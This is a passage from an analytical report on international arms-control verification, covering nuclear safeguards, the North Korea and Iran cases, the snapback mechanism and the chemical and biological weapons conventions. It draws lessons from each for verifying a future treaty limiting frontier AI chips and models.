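Iraq came close to making a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Part of the secret work took place in buildings next to the ones they inspected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency learned of the programme only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also planned to take uranium from a reactor under safeguards, but it dropped the plan when coalition bombing destroyed equipment it needed to make the uranium usable in a weapon.

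The standard agreement limited routine inspections to declared sites. The agency could ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but in practice it first needed credible evidence of a violation, which was hard to get without an inspection. Baker lists several explanations for this gap. The negotiators thought building a complete production chain in secret would be too difficult for most states, and they expected intelligence services to find and report any that appeared. They also saw no good way for the agency to search for hidden plants, and doubted that governments would accept inspectors with the right to go almost anywhere.

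After 1991 the agency began using powers it had neglected, including the right to receive design information earlier and to take environmental samples. It needed new consent from states for wider powers, which it sought through the Additional Protocol, a model agreement adopted in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must also declare its uranium mines, its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can generally visit these places with 24 hours' notice.

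Inspectors can also ask to take samples almost anywhere else in the country, for instance by wiping a surface with a cloth to collect uranium particles. If the host country says it cannot provide access to a particular location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, such as by letting inspectors into a neighboring location.

Baker finds no known major failure of this stronger system. That record offers only limited reassurance, because there is no known case of a state trying to build a secret plant for making bomb material while the protocol was in force there. Each government also decides for itself whether to adopt the protocol.

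If a state has accepted both agreements, the agency can eventually draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency had done so for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63. Even after years of access, it has not been able to settle whether the declarations of nearly half these states are complete.

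Inspectors who are allowed to go anywhere still need to know where to look. Baker examined the four states where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and found that its routine procedures had not led it to the facilities in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from intelligence services were the main or only reason it started looking. In Iraq, it was using special powers that the UN Security Council had granted it after the Gulf War.

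Intelligence services may be mistaken or have their own motives, so samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) give other governments evidence they can believe. But the agency has to locate a site before it can take samples there. In November 2026 it did not know the exact location of an underground enrichment site at Isfahan in Iran, or whether the site held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

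### North Korea was caught and carried on

Soon after North Korea accepted safeguards in 1992, inspectors found that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Chemical analysis helped them because one form of plutonium decays into americium, with a half-life of about 14 years. The proportions of the two in a sample indicate roughly when someone last purified the plutonium, and inspectors can compare that date with the operator's account. False declarations can be useful to inspectors because, as Baker points out, compulsory reporting forces a dishonest state to tell detailed lies, which are easier to disprove.

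The United States then tipped off the agency about suspected sites that North Korea had not declared. The government refused a special inspection, and the agency reported the country to the Security Council in 1993. Years of diplomacy followed, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, more than a decade after inspectors had detected its false declaration.

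### Where a veto can end the matter

The agency's inspectors send their findings to its Board of Governors, whose 35 member states vote on whether a state is in non-compliance and whether to report it to the Security Council. The board can act without proof of a weapons programme if the agency cannot verify compliance. In practice, Baker observes, the agency tends to save such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

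The NPT specifies no penalties. The IAEA can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of material and equipment, and suspend a member's privileges, but none of these would do much to deter a government determined to have a bomb. The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and those five are also the nuclear powers the NPT recognises.

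The IAEA board has reported Iran to the UN Security Council twice. After the first report, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and then passed a series of sanctions resolutions, which it later suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal. The board reported Iran again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely.

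That vote came 15 months after the board had found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran had since kept inspectors out of the damaged ones. The more urgent problem by then was that the agency could no longer verify the location of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which contains about ten significant quantities of uranium-235. The agency had reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter that its goal was to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month (IAEA, 2025).

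In response to the September resolution, Iran's ambassador to the agency said the strikes had made safe access impossible. That explanation is convenient for a government with something to hide, but after a bombing it could also be true. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem in their account of Iraq. A state may refuse access to hide a violation or to protect itself from attack.

An AI treaty that copied the NPT's procedure of referring violations to the UN Security Council would have a worse veto problem. Under the NPT, the permanent members mostly use their vetoes to protect friendly states. The United States and China would be the main parties to a treaty limiting frontier AI, and either could veto sanctions against itself. Such a treaty would also depend on inspecting major powers, where the IAEA has the least experience because the nuclear powers choose which of their plants to offer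 for inspection.

### Borrowing the agency's tools

Lawfare reports that scholars and public figures, including OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, have suggested the IAEA as a model for international AI institutions. Two studies focus instead on the agency's methods.

Baker's 2023 study reviewed how inspectors verified compliance with the NPT and related treaties, the US-Russian missile treaties, and the nuclear test bans. It found a comparable or harder nuclear case for each of the main objections to inspecting AI chips: the exposure of secrets, the cost, and the lack of legal precedent. This argument for political feasibility depends on engineers first finding a secure way to check the hardware. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of AI inspections at or below that of nuclear safeguards, but they date from when the AI industry was far smaller.

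An appendix sketches how chip accounting might work. Every advanced chip would have a unique identifier and an entry in an international register. Instruments on chip-making machines would count the chips produced. Inspectors would watch for unexplained purchases of manufacturing materials, and at data centres they would pick identifiers at random from the register and ask to see the matching chips.

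*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, covers 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. Krawec sorted them by where their information comes from: the state itself, the agency's own fieldwork, or other sources such as news reports and tips from governments. Analysts compare these streams, so a lie in one may conflict with evidence in another. For each tool, Krawec looked for an equivalent for AI models and for computing hardware, and considered how complex it would be, whether it needed international cooperation, who would support it and how soon it could start.

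The paper discusses three tools in detail:

| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information, updated twice a day and checked by analysts | A public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a state's agreements require | Developers' reports on incidents, safety tests and outside audits | Medium |
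| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

These ratings are one specialist's judgements about how easily someone could introduce each tool, and are a poor guide to how much cheating it would catch. The database scores highly because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission, but a government hiding a data centre would try to keep the centre out of the public record. The hardware list would be much stronger evidence once inspectors had checked it, but it scores low because no international body has the power to demand it.

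### Chips can be counted, but models multiply

For accounting purposes, a chip is more like a fuel assembly than a vat of dissolved plutonium because it stays whole. The number unaccounted for should therefore be zero, without any allowance for measurement error. If 1,000 chips were missing from a data centre that had registered 100,000, a random check of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting that some were missing. If only 100 were missing, the chance would fall to 26 per cent.

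It is harder to say whether 100 missing chips would matter. The agency could base its 8 kg threshold for plutonium on the amount needed to make a bomb, but nobody has established a comparable threshold for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls chips the "fundamental substrate" of AI development. It uses the amount of computation used in training as a proxy for danger because the science of AI safety is not yet advanced enough to support a better rule.

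Baker notes that the supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than the one for uranium, which should make a secret chip factory harder to build than a secret enrichment plant. However, a hidden data centre, unlike an enrichment plant, would not release telltale particles that inspectors could collect with a cloth.

Like AI chips, nuclear material has peaceful and military uses, but it usually needs processing before it can go into a weapon. Someone must enrich the uranium further or separate the plutonium from used fuel, and both processes leave physical evidence. AI chips need no such conversion. The closest nuclear equivalent to using declared chips for prohibited work is what the International Atomic Energy Agency calls misuse, such as making plutonium in a declared reactor by adding undeclared uranium. Inspectors can look for physical signs of misuse in a reactor, but for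 chips they would need compute accounting, which checks whether the declared work matches all the computing the chips could have done.

The accounting equation fails altogether for finished models. It works for plutonium because removing a kilogram from the plant reduces the amount left there. Suppose a developer declares one model at the start of the year, reports no shipments and still has the model in December. The amount unaccounted for is zero, even if an employee sent a copy of the weights abroad in June.

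## Chemical and biological weapons: private industry and unused inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives international inspectors access to private factories because many of the substances it controls have ordinary uses. Ink makers use thiodiglycol, which is one chemical step from mustard gas. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, covers technology that also has many civilian uses, but it has no inspectors.

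### Inspectors in private factories

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical report it to their government, which declares it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The treaty sorts these chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. It has separate rules for each schedule and for other chemical plants that could switch to making more dangerous chemicals.

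| Category | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for purposes such as research and protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Routine inspections of up to 96 hours, at 48 hours' notice |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Routine inspections of up to 24 hours, at 120 hours' notice |
| Other organic chemical plants | Makers of many ordinary products | Same as Schedule 3 |

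Small producers face fewer checks. A plant must declare a Schedule 3 chemical once it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, but routine inspections start only above 200 tonnes. Inspectors check that the plant's activities match its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. Any samples they send away go to independent laboratories that must keep passing proficiency tests, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), so an accused government doesn't have to trust a rival's chemists.

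The main American chemical industry association helped shape these rules and lobbied for the treaty. It had a commercial reason to do so, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. The preamble, reproduced by the University of Oslo, also commits members to promoting free trade in chemicals. An AI treaty could offer companies a similar bargain by restricting chip sales to countries that refuse to join.

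### The right to inspect anywhere

Under the procedure set out in FAS's *Article IX*, any member state can request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Governments have few chances to stop the process. The accusing state sends its request, with the information behind its suspicion, to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council at the same time. The director-general checks that the request meets the formal requirements and gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country.

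The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members (31 votes) judge the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If 11 members are absent, the inspection goes ahead. A state's allies would have to win over most of the council to protect it.

Once inside, inspectors work under managed access. The host must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance, but it may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. Under the treaty's Verification Annex, it can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask inspectors to pick a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, so inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes.

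Limiting chemical analysis to a yes-or-no answer works because a laboratory can recognise sarin. Confidential computing could give AI inspectors a similar answer, but negotiators would first have to agree on a test that separates forbidden from permitted computation.

The host also has time to prepare. The annex allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site, so the host may have five days from the first notice. Inspectors can watch the exits for part of that time, and chemical residues are hard to scrub out of pipes. Five days would be far too long at a data centre, where an operator could delete a model and its records in minutes.

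### Why nobody has used it

No challenge inspection has ever taken place. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested one. A government has to make the accusation because neither the OPCW nor its director-general can ask to investigate a suspicious site on their own authority, as the think tank FDD (2021) points out.

Governments have several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. An accuser must explain its suspicion, which may reveal how its spies obtained the information. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can present the result as proof of innocence, even if it moved the evidence before they arrived. The council also reviews whether the accuser abused its right and can consider charging the accuser for the inspection. The accused state may retaliate with its own request. Each year without a challenge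 inspection also makes the first one a bigger diplomatic event.

States also have less confrontational options than requesting an inspection. For example, a state can ask another for clarification, and the other must answer within ten days. This can resolve honest misunderstandings, but it also lets governments look active while they put off requesting an inspection.

### Syria: investigation without a challenge

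Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of airstrikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. OPCW experts then spent years questioning gaps in its declaration while reports of new attacks continued.

Members responded to chemical attacks in Syria with almost every available measure except a challenge inspection. The OPCW sent fact-finding missions to establish whether attacks had happened. A joint UN-OPCW body identified those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017, and in 2018 members gave the OPCW its own team to do this. In 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. This was the organisation's first formal finding that a member had used chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's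 *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The council backed a decision against Syria by 29 votes to three, with nine abstentions. Members suspended Syria's rights in the organisation in April 2021, four years after the attacks.

That vote suggests that Syria's supporters could not have blocked a challenge inspection, because they had three votes and blocking an inspection takes 31. No government was willing to request one.

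*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018. Instead, they launched air strikes a week after an attack on the town of Douma. OPCW inspectors had seen nothing prohibited at one of the targets, the Barzah research centre, the previous November. A challenge inspection might have shown whether they had missed something, but the Syrian government controlled the roads and could have emptied the building first, so the inspection might also have given Syria another clean report.

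Inspectors got a better look only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government offered to cooperate. In 2025 the OPCW said that more than 100 undeclared sites, the kind that challenge inspections exist to check, might have been involved in chemical weapons work, in addition to the roughly two dozen that Assad's government had declared.

### A ban without inspectors

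The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials doubted their military value, so it had less need for proof that others were doing the same. The Soviet Union opposed on-site inspection. The resulting treaty lets states consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Inspection would have been difficult anyway. Early efforts at control even considered restrictions on breweries, because their equipment can also produce biological weapons (Lewis, 2026, *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*). The treaty bans materials and technology according to their purpose, a rule analysts call the general purpose criterion. A laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe for vaccine research, in amounts suited to that work, but not for a weapon. *The BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) explains that the criterion extends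 the ban to pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. It also means that inspectors have to try to establish what someone intends. For this reason, some experts now believe that true verification may be impossible (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*).

The Soviet government used the overlap with civilian work to hide a biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, nominally a civilian biotechnology organisation, ran the programme from 1973 to 1991. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

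A large clue to the Soviet programme came in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site. The programme's scale became known only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek, a senior official, moved to the United States in 1992. Since 1987 treaty members had been sending each other annual reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks as a confidence-building measure, but a government could leave a secret programme out of its report. The case explains the interest in whistleblower schemes for AI, although treaty members cannot count on a senior insider defecting in time.

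### Twenty-one measures and a failed protocol

In 1991 the members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether there were better scientific ways to verify compliance. The experts met four times over the next two years and assessed 21 possible measures, singly and in combination. Some, such as studying publications, satellite images and trade data, needed no access to a site. Others included interviews, audits, sampling, medical examinations and permanent monitoring. The experts considered each measure's cost, its ability to distinguish permitted from prohibited work, and its risk to trade secrets. They reported in 1993 that some of the measures would help strengthen the treaty.

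A separate negotiating group, which first met in 1995, tried to turn these ideas into law. By March 2001 its chairman had produced a 210-page draft protocol that would have created an international organisation to visit declared facilities and investigate suspicious ones. In July the new George W. Bush administration rejected the draft and its approach, and the talks collapsed.

The administration thought the protocol would detect too little cheating. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, warned that a cheat could "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". A weapons team could work in a laboratory too small or ordinary to require declaration. The administration also feared that visits would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

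Supporters of the protocol could answer that its investigations were not confined to declared sites, and that even a modest chance of exposure might deter a government. They could also point to managed access, which chemical companies had already accepted. Critics of the American decision, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, said it undermined non-proliferation and was inconsistent with the US government's own warnings about biological weapons in Iraq.

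The two American objections were hard to satisfy together, because more intrusive inspections would catch more cheating but also expose more secrets. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. The objection about secrets was also stronger than the chemical precedent suggests, because microbes can reproduce. An inspector who left a drug factory with a swab might be carrying the company's production strain. AI developers have the same worry about their weights, so they may resist inspection more like drug companies than like chemical companies.

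### The talks in Geneva

Members did not formally put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. The administration never gave details. American officials held an event in Geneva that December, but The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that they barely touched on verification and described uses of AI such as helping countries fill in their annual reports.

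The working group decides by consensus, and it missed its own December 2025 target to finish a report. By late August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because any delegation can withdraw its agreement to a paragraph until all have accepted the whole report. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States still had questions about the words "legally-binding" in the section on verification. Export controls also remained deeply contested, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

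The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty, which now has 189 parties, provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Even if the session succeeded on verification, it would only recommend that next year's review conference create another group to discuss possible measures, and inspectors would still be years away.

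For now, the only standing way to investigate an alleged biological attack is a separate mechanism that lets the UN Secretary-General send experts. In October, Russia and 17 other countries asked Secretary-General Guterres to review it, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

CBW Events credits the treaty with a major part in preventing biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators had feared. But most governments may also have stayed away from these weapons because they are unpredictable and can infect the attacker's own side. Advanced AI has no comparable drawback to discourage its use.

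### Inspections without an accuser

Researchers at Uppsala University have looked for a way round the reluctance to accuse. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They reached three findings:

- Bilateral treaties used party-on-party inspection, as the missile treaties did, 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4 per cent of the time, against 4.9 per cent for bilateral ones.
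- All ten clauses in the data that protected national technical means from interference were in bilateral treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment.
- Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, at eight or nine times the rate of party-on-party inspectors.

This work came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and deserves limited weight. The data describe what negotiators wrote into treaties, not which mechanisms caught violations. Institutional inspectors account for less than half of the multilateral cases, which is a weaker precedent than the researchers suggest. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe had 22 signatories and protected national technical means by banning both interference and concealment, so the researchers are mistaken that such protection would be novel in a multilateral AI treaty.

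Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation, modelled on the OPCW, to run a Global AI Monitoring Network. The network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and information that companies volunteer. An anomaly in the computing data would start an inspection automatically, without any state having to accuse another. They argue that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron. A draft treaty to halt superintelligence also provides for challenge inspections, so it could face the same problem.

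States would probably not accept automatic triggers in this form. The researchers borrow part of their design from the network that detects nuclear tests, which cannot send inspectors. Under the 1996 test-ban treaty, a state must request an inspection and at least 30 of 51 council members must approve it. Governments that wanted a human decision before inspecting a possible nuclear explosion are unlikely to let a jump in electricity use trigger an inspection automatically. Whoever set the threshold for an anomaly would also decide how often foreign inspectors entered American and Chinese data centres. Much of the data would also come from the states and companies under suspicion.

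False alarms would be a serious problem even if nobody falsified the data. Suppose the network checks 1,000 data centres every week and wrongly flags one check in 1,000 (both numbers are invented). That would produce 52 false alarms a year. If the network also caught one data centre cheating that year, only one alarm in 53 would be genuine. Requiring two independent signals, each with the same error rate, would cut false alarms to about one every 19 years. But real signals are rarely independent, since a legitimate new cluster increases both chip deliveries and power use. A cheat would also need to hide only one of the two signals to avoid being flagged.

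In a safer design, an alarm would require the operator to preserve its records immediately and explain the anomaly within days. Inspectors would visit only if the explanation was inadequate. States might accept this more readily if a council could cancel a visit by a three-quarters vote, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors could also mix these visits with random ones, so that a visit would not mark the host as a suspect.

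Acting without an agreed procedure can be much worse. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons production. Lewis, who is sceptical of AI agreements, cites the bombing as a mistake. He writes that the plant was suspected of making biological weapons, but the suspicion was of chemical weapons.

### Dual use, pay and speed

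Andersson Sundén and colleagues also give three warnings about comparing AI with older weapons. The first is that sarin has no civilian use, while the same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous as well as whether a substance is present. This is fair, though it understates the difficulty of verifying chemical weapons, since phosgene has both civilian and military uses. The biological weapons treaty is the closer comparison, but its members have never agreed on inspections.

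Pay is a more practical difficulty, since international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW also loses experience because it makes its staff leave after seven years. Higher pay may not be enough. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving an AI agency some constructive research as well, recalling that American planners in 1946 worried that purely policing work would not attract good people to nuclear control.

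The last warning is that an AI treaty would need faster updates than the chemical treaty. The chemical treaty's 1997 procedures still largely work because the weapons have changed little, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Even so, the chemical treaty needed an update after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, and members took 20 months to agree to add this family of chemicals to Schedule 1. The treaty had always banned Novichoks as weapons, because it covers any toxic chemical held for a hostile purpose, but the schedules determine what companies must declare and what inspectors look for. A similar delay in updating an AI treaty could last longer than a generation of models.

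## The Iran nuclear deal: disputed enforcement after verified compliance

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) with Britain, France, Germany, the European Union, the United States, Russia and China (the "E3/EU+3"). Iran accepted tighter limits and closer inspection than the NPT requires, in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran later went far beyond the limits. By the end of 2025, governments disagreed about whether UN sanctions on Iran were in force.

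### Limits and monitoring

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form used in bombs, from under 1 per cent in natural uranium to about 90 per cent for weapons. The deal kept Iran far below that level, but each commitment had an end date, counted from January 2016, when the deal took full effect.

| Commitment | Duration |
|---|---|
| Use at most 5,060 first-generation centrifuges to enrich uranium at the Natanz plant | 10 years |
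| Enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas | 15 years |
| Do no enrichment at the Fordow plant | 15 years |
| Let inspectors track the rotors and bellows used in centrifuges | 20 years |
| Let inspectors track all uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

The stockpile limit left Iran with too little material for a bomb. The permitted 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium. At 3.67 per cent enrichment, that includes 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg.

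Inspectors could visit Natanz every day. Instruments there measured enrichment levels while the plant ran, and electronic seals transmitted their status to inspectors on site. Inspectors also tracked uranium ore and centrifuge parts to check that Iran had declared all its enrichment plants, because a secret plant would have needed a secret supply of both.

If inspectors suspected nuclear work at an undeclared site, they first had to give Iran their reasons and ask for an explanation, with no deadline for an answer. If the answer did not satisfy them, they could request access. Iran and the agency then had 14 days to agree on a visit or an alternative. If they could not agree, a Joint Commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide, by consensus or at least five votes, what to advise Iran to do, and Iran then had three days to do it.

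The United States, the three European countries and the EU could supply the five votes needed, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access. After the United States left, the remaining Western members had only four votes.

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a US think tank, contrasted this 24-day procedure with the "anytime/anywhere" inspections that the deal's earlier outline had seemed to include. The delay mattered less for uranium work, which leaves physical traces, than for work on computers. Iran promised not to simulate nuclear explosions on computers, but the deal set out no specific way to check this, and Iran could have deleted such a model on the first of the 24 days.

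### How snapback worked

The Security Council lifted its earlier sanctions on Iran once the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had taken the first agreed steps. "Snapback" was the procedure for restoring them, and UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) made it binding. With every stage at its full length, it took 65 days:

1. A party that believed another was breaking the deal complained to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve the dispute.
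2. Foreign ministers could take another 15 days. A three-member advisory board could consider the case alongside them or instead of them, but its opinion was not binding.
3. The Joint Commission had five more days to consider the board's opinion.
4. If the complaining state was still dissatisfied and considered the breach "significant non-performance", it could notify the Security Council.
5. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
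6. If the Council did not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions returned automatically.

The fifth step turned the usual vote round.

| | Ordinary sanctions vote | Snapback vote |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal before the Council | Impose sanctions | Continue sanctions relief |
| Result of a veto | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Result if the Council does nothing | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

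Suppose France accused Iran and the other 14 Council members disagreed. France could veto the resolution to continue relief, and the sanctions would return. Russia, which could have blocked new sanctions with its own veto, could do nothing to stop this.

This arrangement reassured the United States and the Europeans, who could respond to cheating without Russian or Chinese consent. For Iran, it meant a single Western government could end the relief from UN sanctions without convincing a neutral judge. Iran could file complaints too, but the only penalties the Council would restore were those against Iran. Iran's practical remedy was to stop keeping its own commitments, and the E3/EU+3 and Iran included a warning to that effect in the text.

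Snapback was also poorly suited to small violations, because it restored six sanctions resolutions at once. It was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, so any state that wanted to use it had to notify the Council by mid-September.

### Compliance, withdrawal and breach

The IAEA found in February 2017 that Iran's uranium stockpile was well below the limit. According to USIP's *Timeline*, the stockpile had reportedly come close to the limit earlier that year, before a large amount of uranium stuck in pipes was reclassified as unrecoverable. In March 2018 the agency's director-general, Yukiya Amano, told its board that Iran was implementing its commitments (Iran Watch, *Iran is Implementing Nuclear-related JCPOA Commitments, Director General Amano Tells IAEA Board*, 2018).

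Donald Trump announced the American withdrawal on 8 May 2018. The next day Amano again confirmed Iran's compliance in *Déclaration de Yukiya Amano, Directeur général de l'AIEA* and called the inspections in Iran the world's most robust. In its next report, the agency found Iran still within the limits but rebuked it for responding too slowly to some inspection requests, according to Reuters. In May 2019 Iran announced that it no longer felt bound by the stockpile limits. Later that month, on 20 May, it held 174.1 kg of enriched uranium, which was still within the limit, according to Israel National News.

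Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020. Later that year the United States tried to trigger snapback, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant, but the attempt failed. Iran's Foreign Ministry now cites that failure as confirmation that a state cannot leave the deal and still use its penalties.

In February 2021 Iran stopped implementing its nuclear commitments altogether. It then enriched uranium to 60 per cent and built a stockpile almost 50 times the permitted size, according to the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). It also stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. In 2023, Israel National News reported, it barred a third of the IAEA's core inspection team, including the most experienced members.

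### The strikes and the 2025 snapback

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. American forces joined on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Israel had never been a party to the 2015 deal and the United States had left it, so the heaviest punishment came from outside the deal's procedures.

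The three European governments notified the Security Council on 28 August. A vote on 19 September failed to preserve the sanctions relief. A week later, the Council also rejected a Russian-Chinese proposal for a six-month delay (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025). The old sanctions returned on 28 September under Resolution 2231's timetable.

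Iran, Russia and China called the European notification void, arguing that the Europeans had not kept their own commitments and had never properly completed the dispute procedure. The Europeans answered that they had opened the procedure in 2020 and had met the resolution's conditions. This disagreement was possible because the deal called for the accuser to describe its efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure, while the binding resolution required only a notification from a participant that believed a significant violation had occurred.

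According to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work, the Europeans and their supporters consider all the old sanctions restored, along with the committee and expert panel that oversee them. China, Russia and Iran say that Resolution 2231 expired in October and that the Council's consideration of the issue ended with it. Reversing the vote stopped Russia and China from vetoing the sanctions, but it could not make them enforce sanctions they regarded as illegal.

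### Where the inspectors are now

In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed another resolution on Iran. In February 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Satellites could not show whether the uranium was still there, and Iran did not agree to the inspection the agency requested.

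American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 26 February. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end that war. Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that the draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that the IAEA's current head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they could visit only after a final deal.

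Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites in November. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle remained. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to the state outlet Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

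### Too weak, or broken by the other side?

Critics who think the deal was too weak can point to its end dates. Even if every party had complied, the cap on centrifuges would have ended in January 2026 and the limits on enrichment and stockpiles in January 2031, after which Iran could legally have built a much larger programme. The IAEA's 2018 confirmations also covered only the deal's commitments and did not establish that Iran had declared everything. The IAEA board's 2025 finding of non-compliance concerned undeclared sites.

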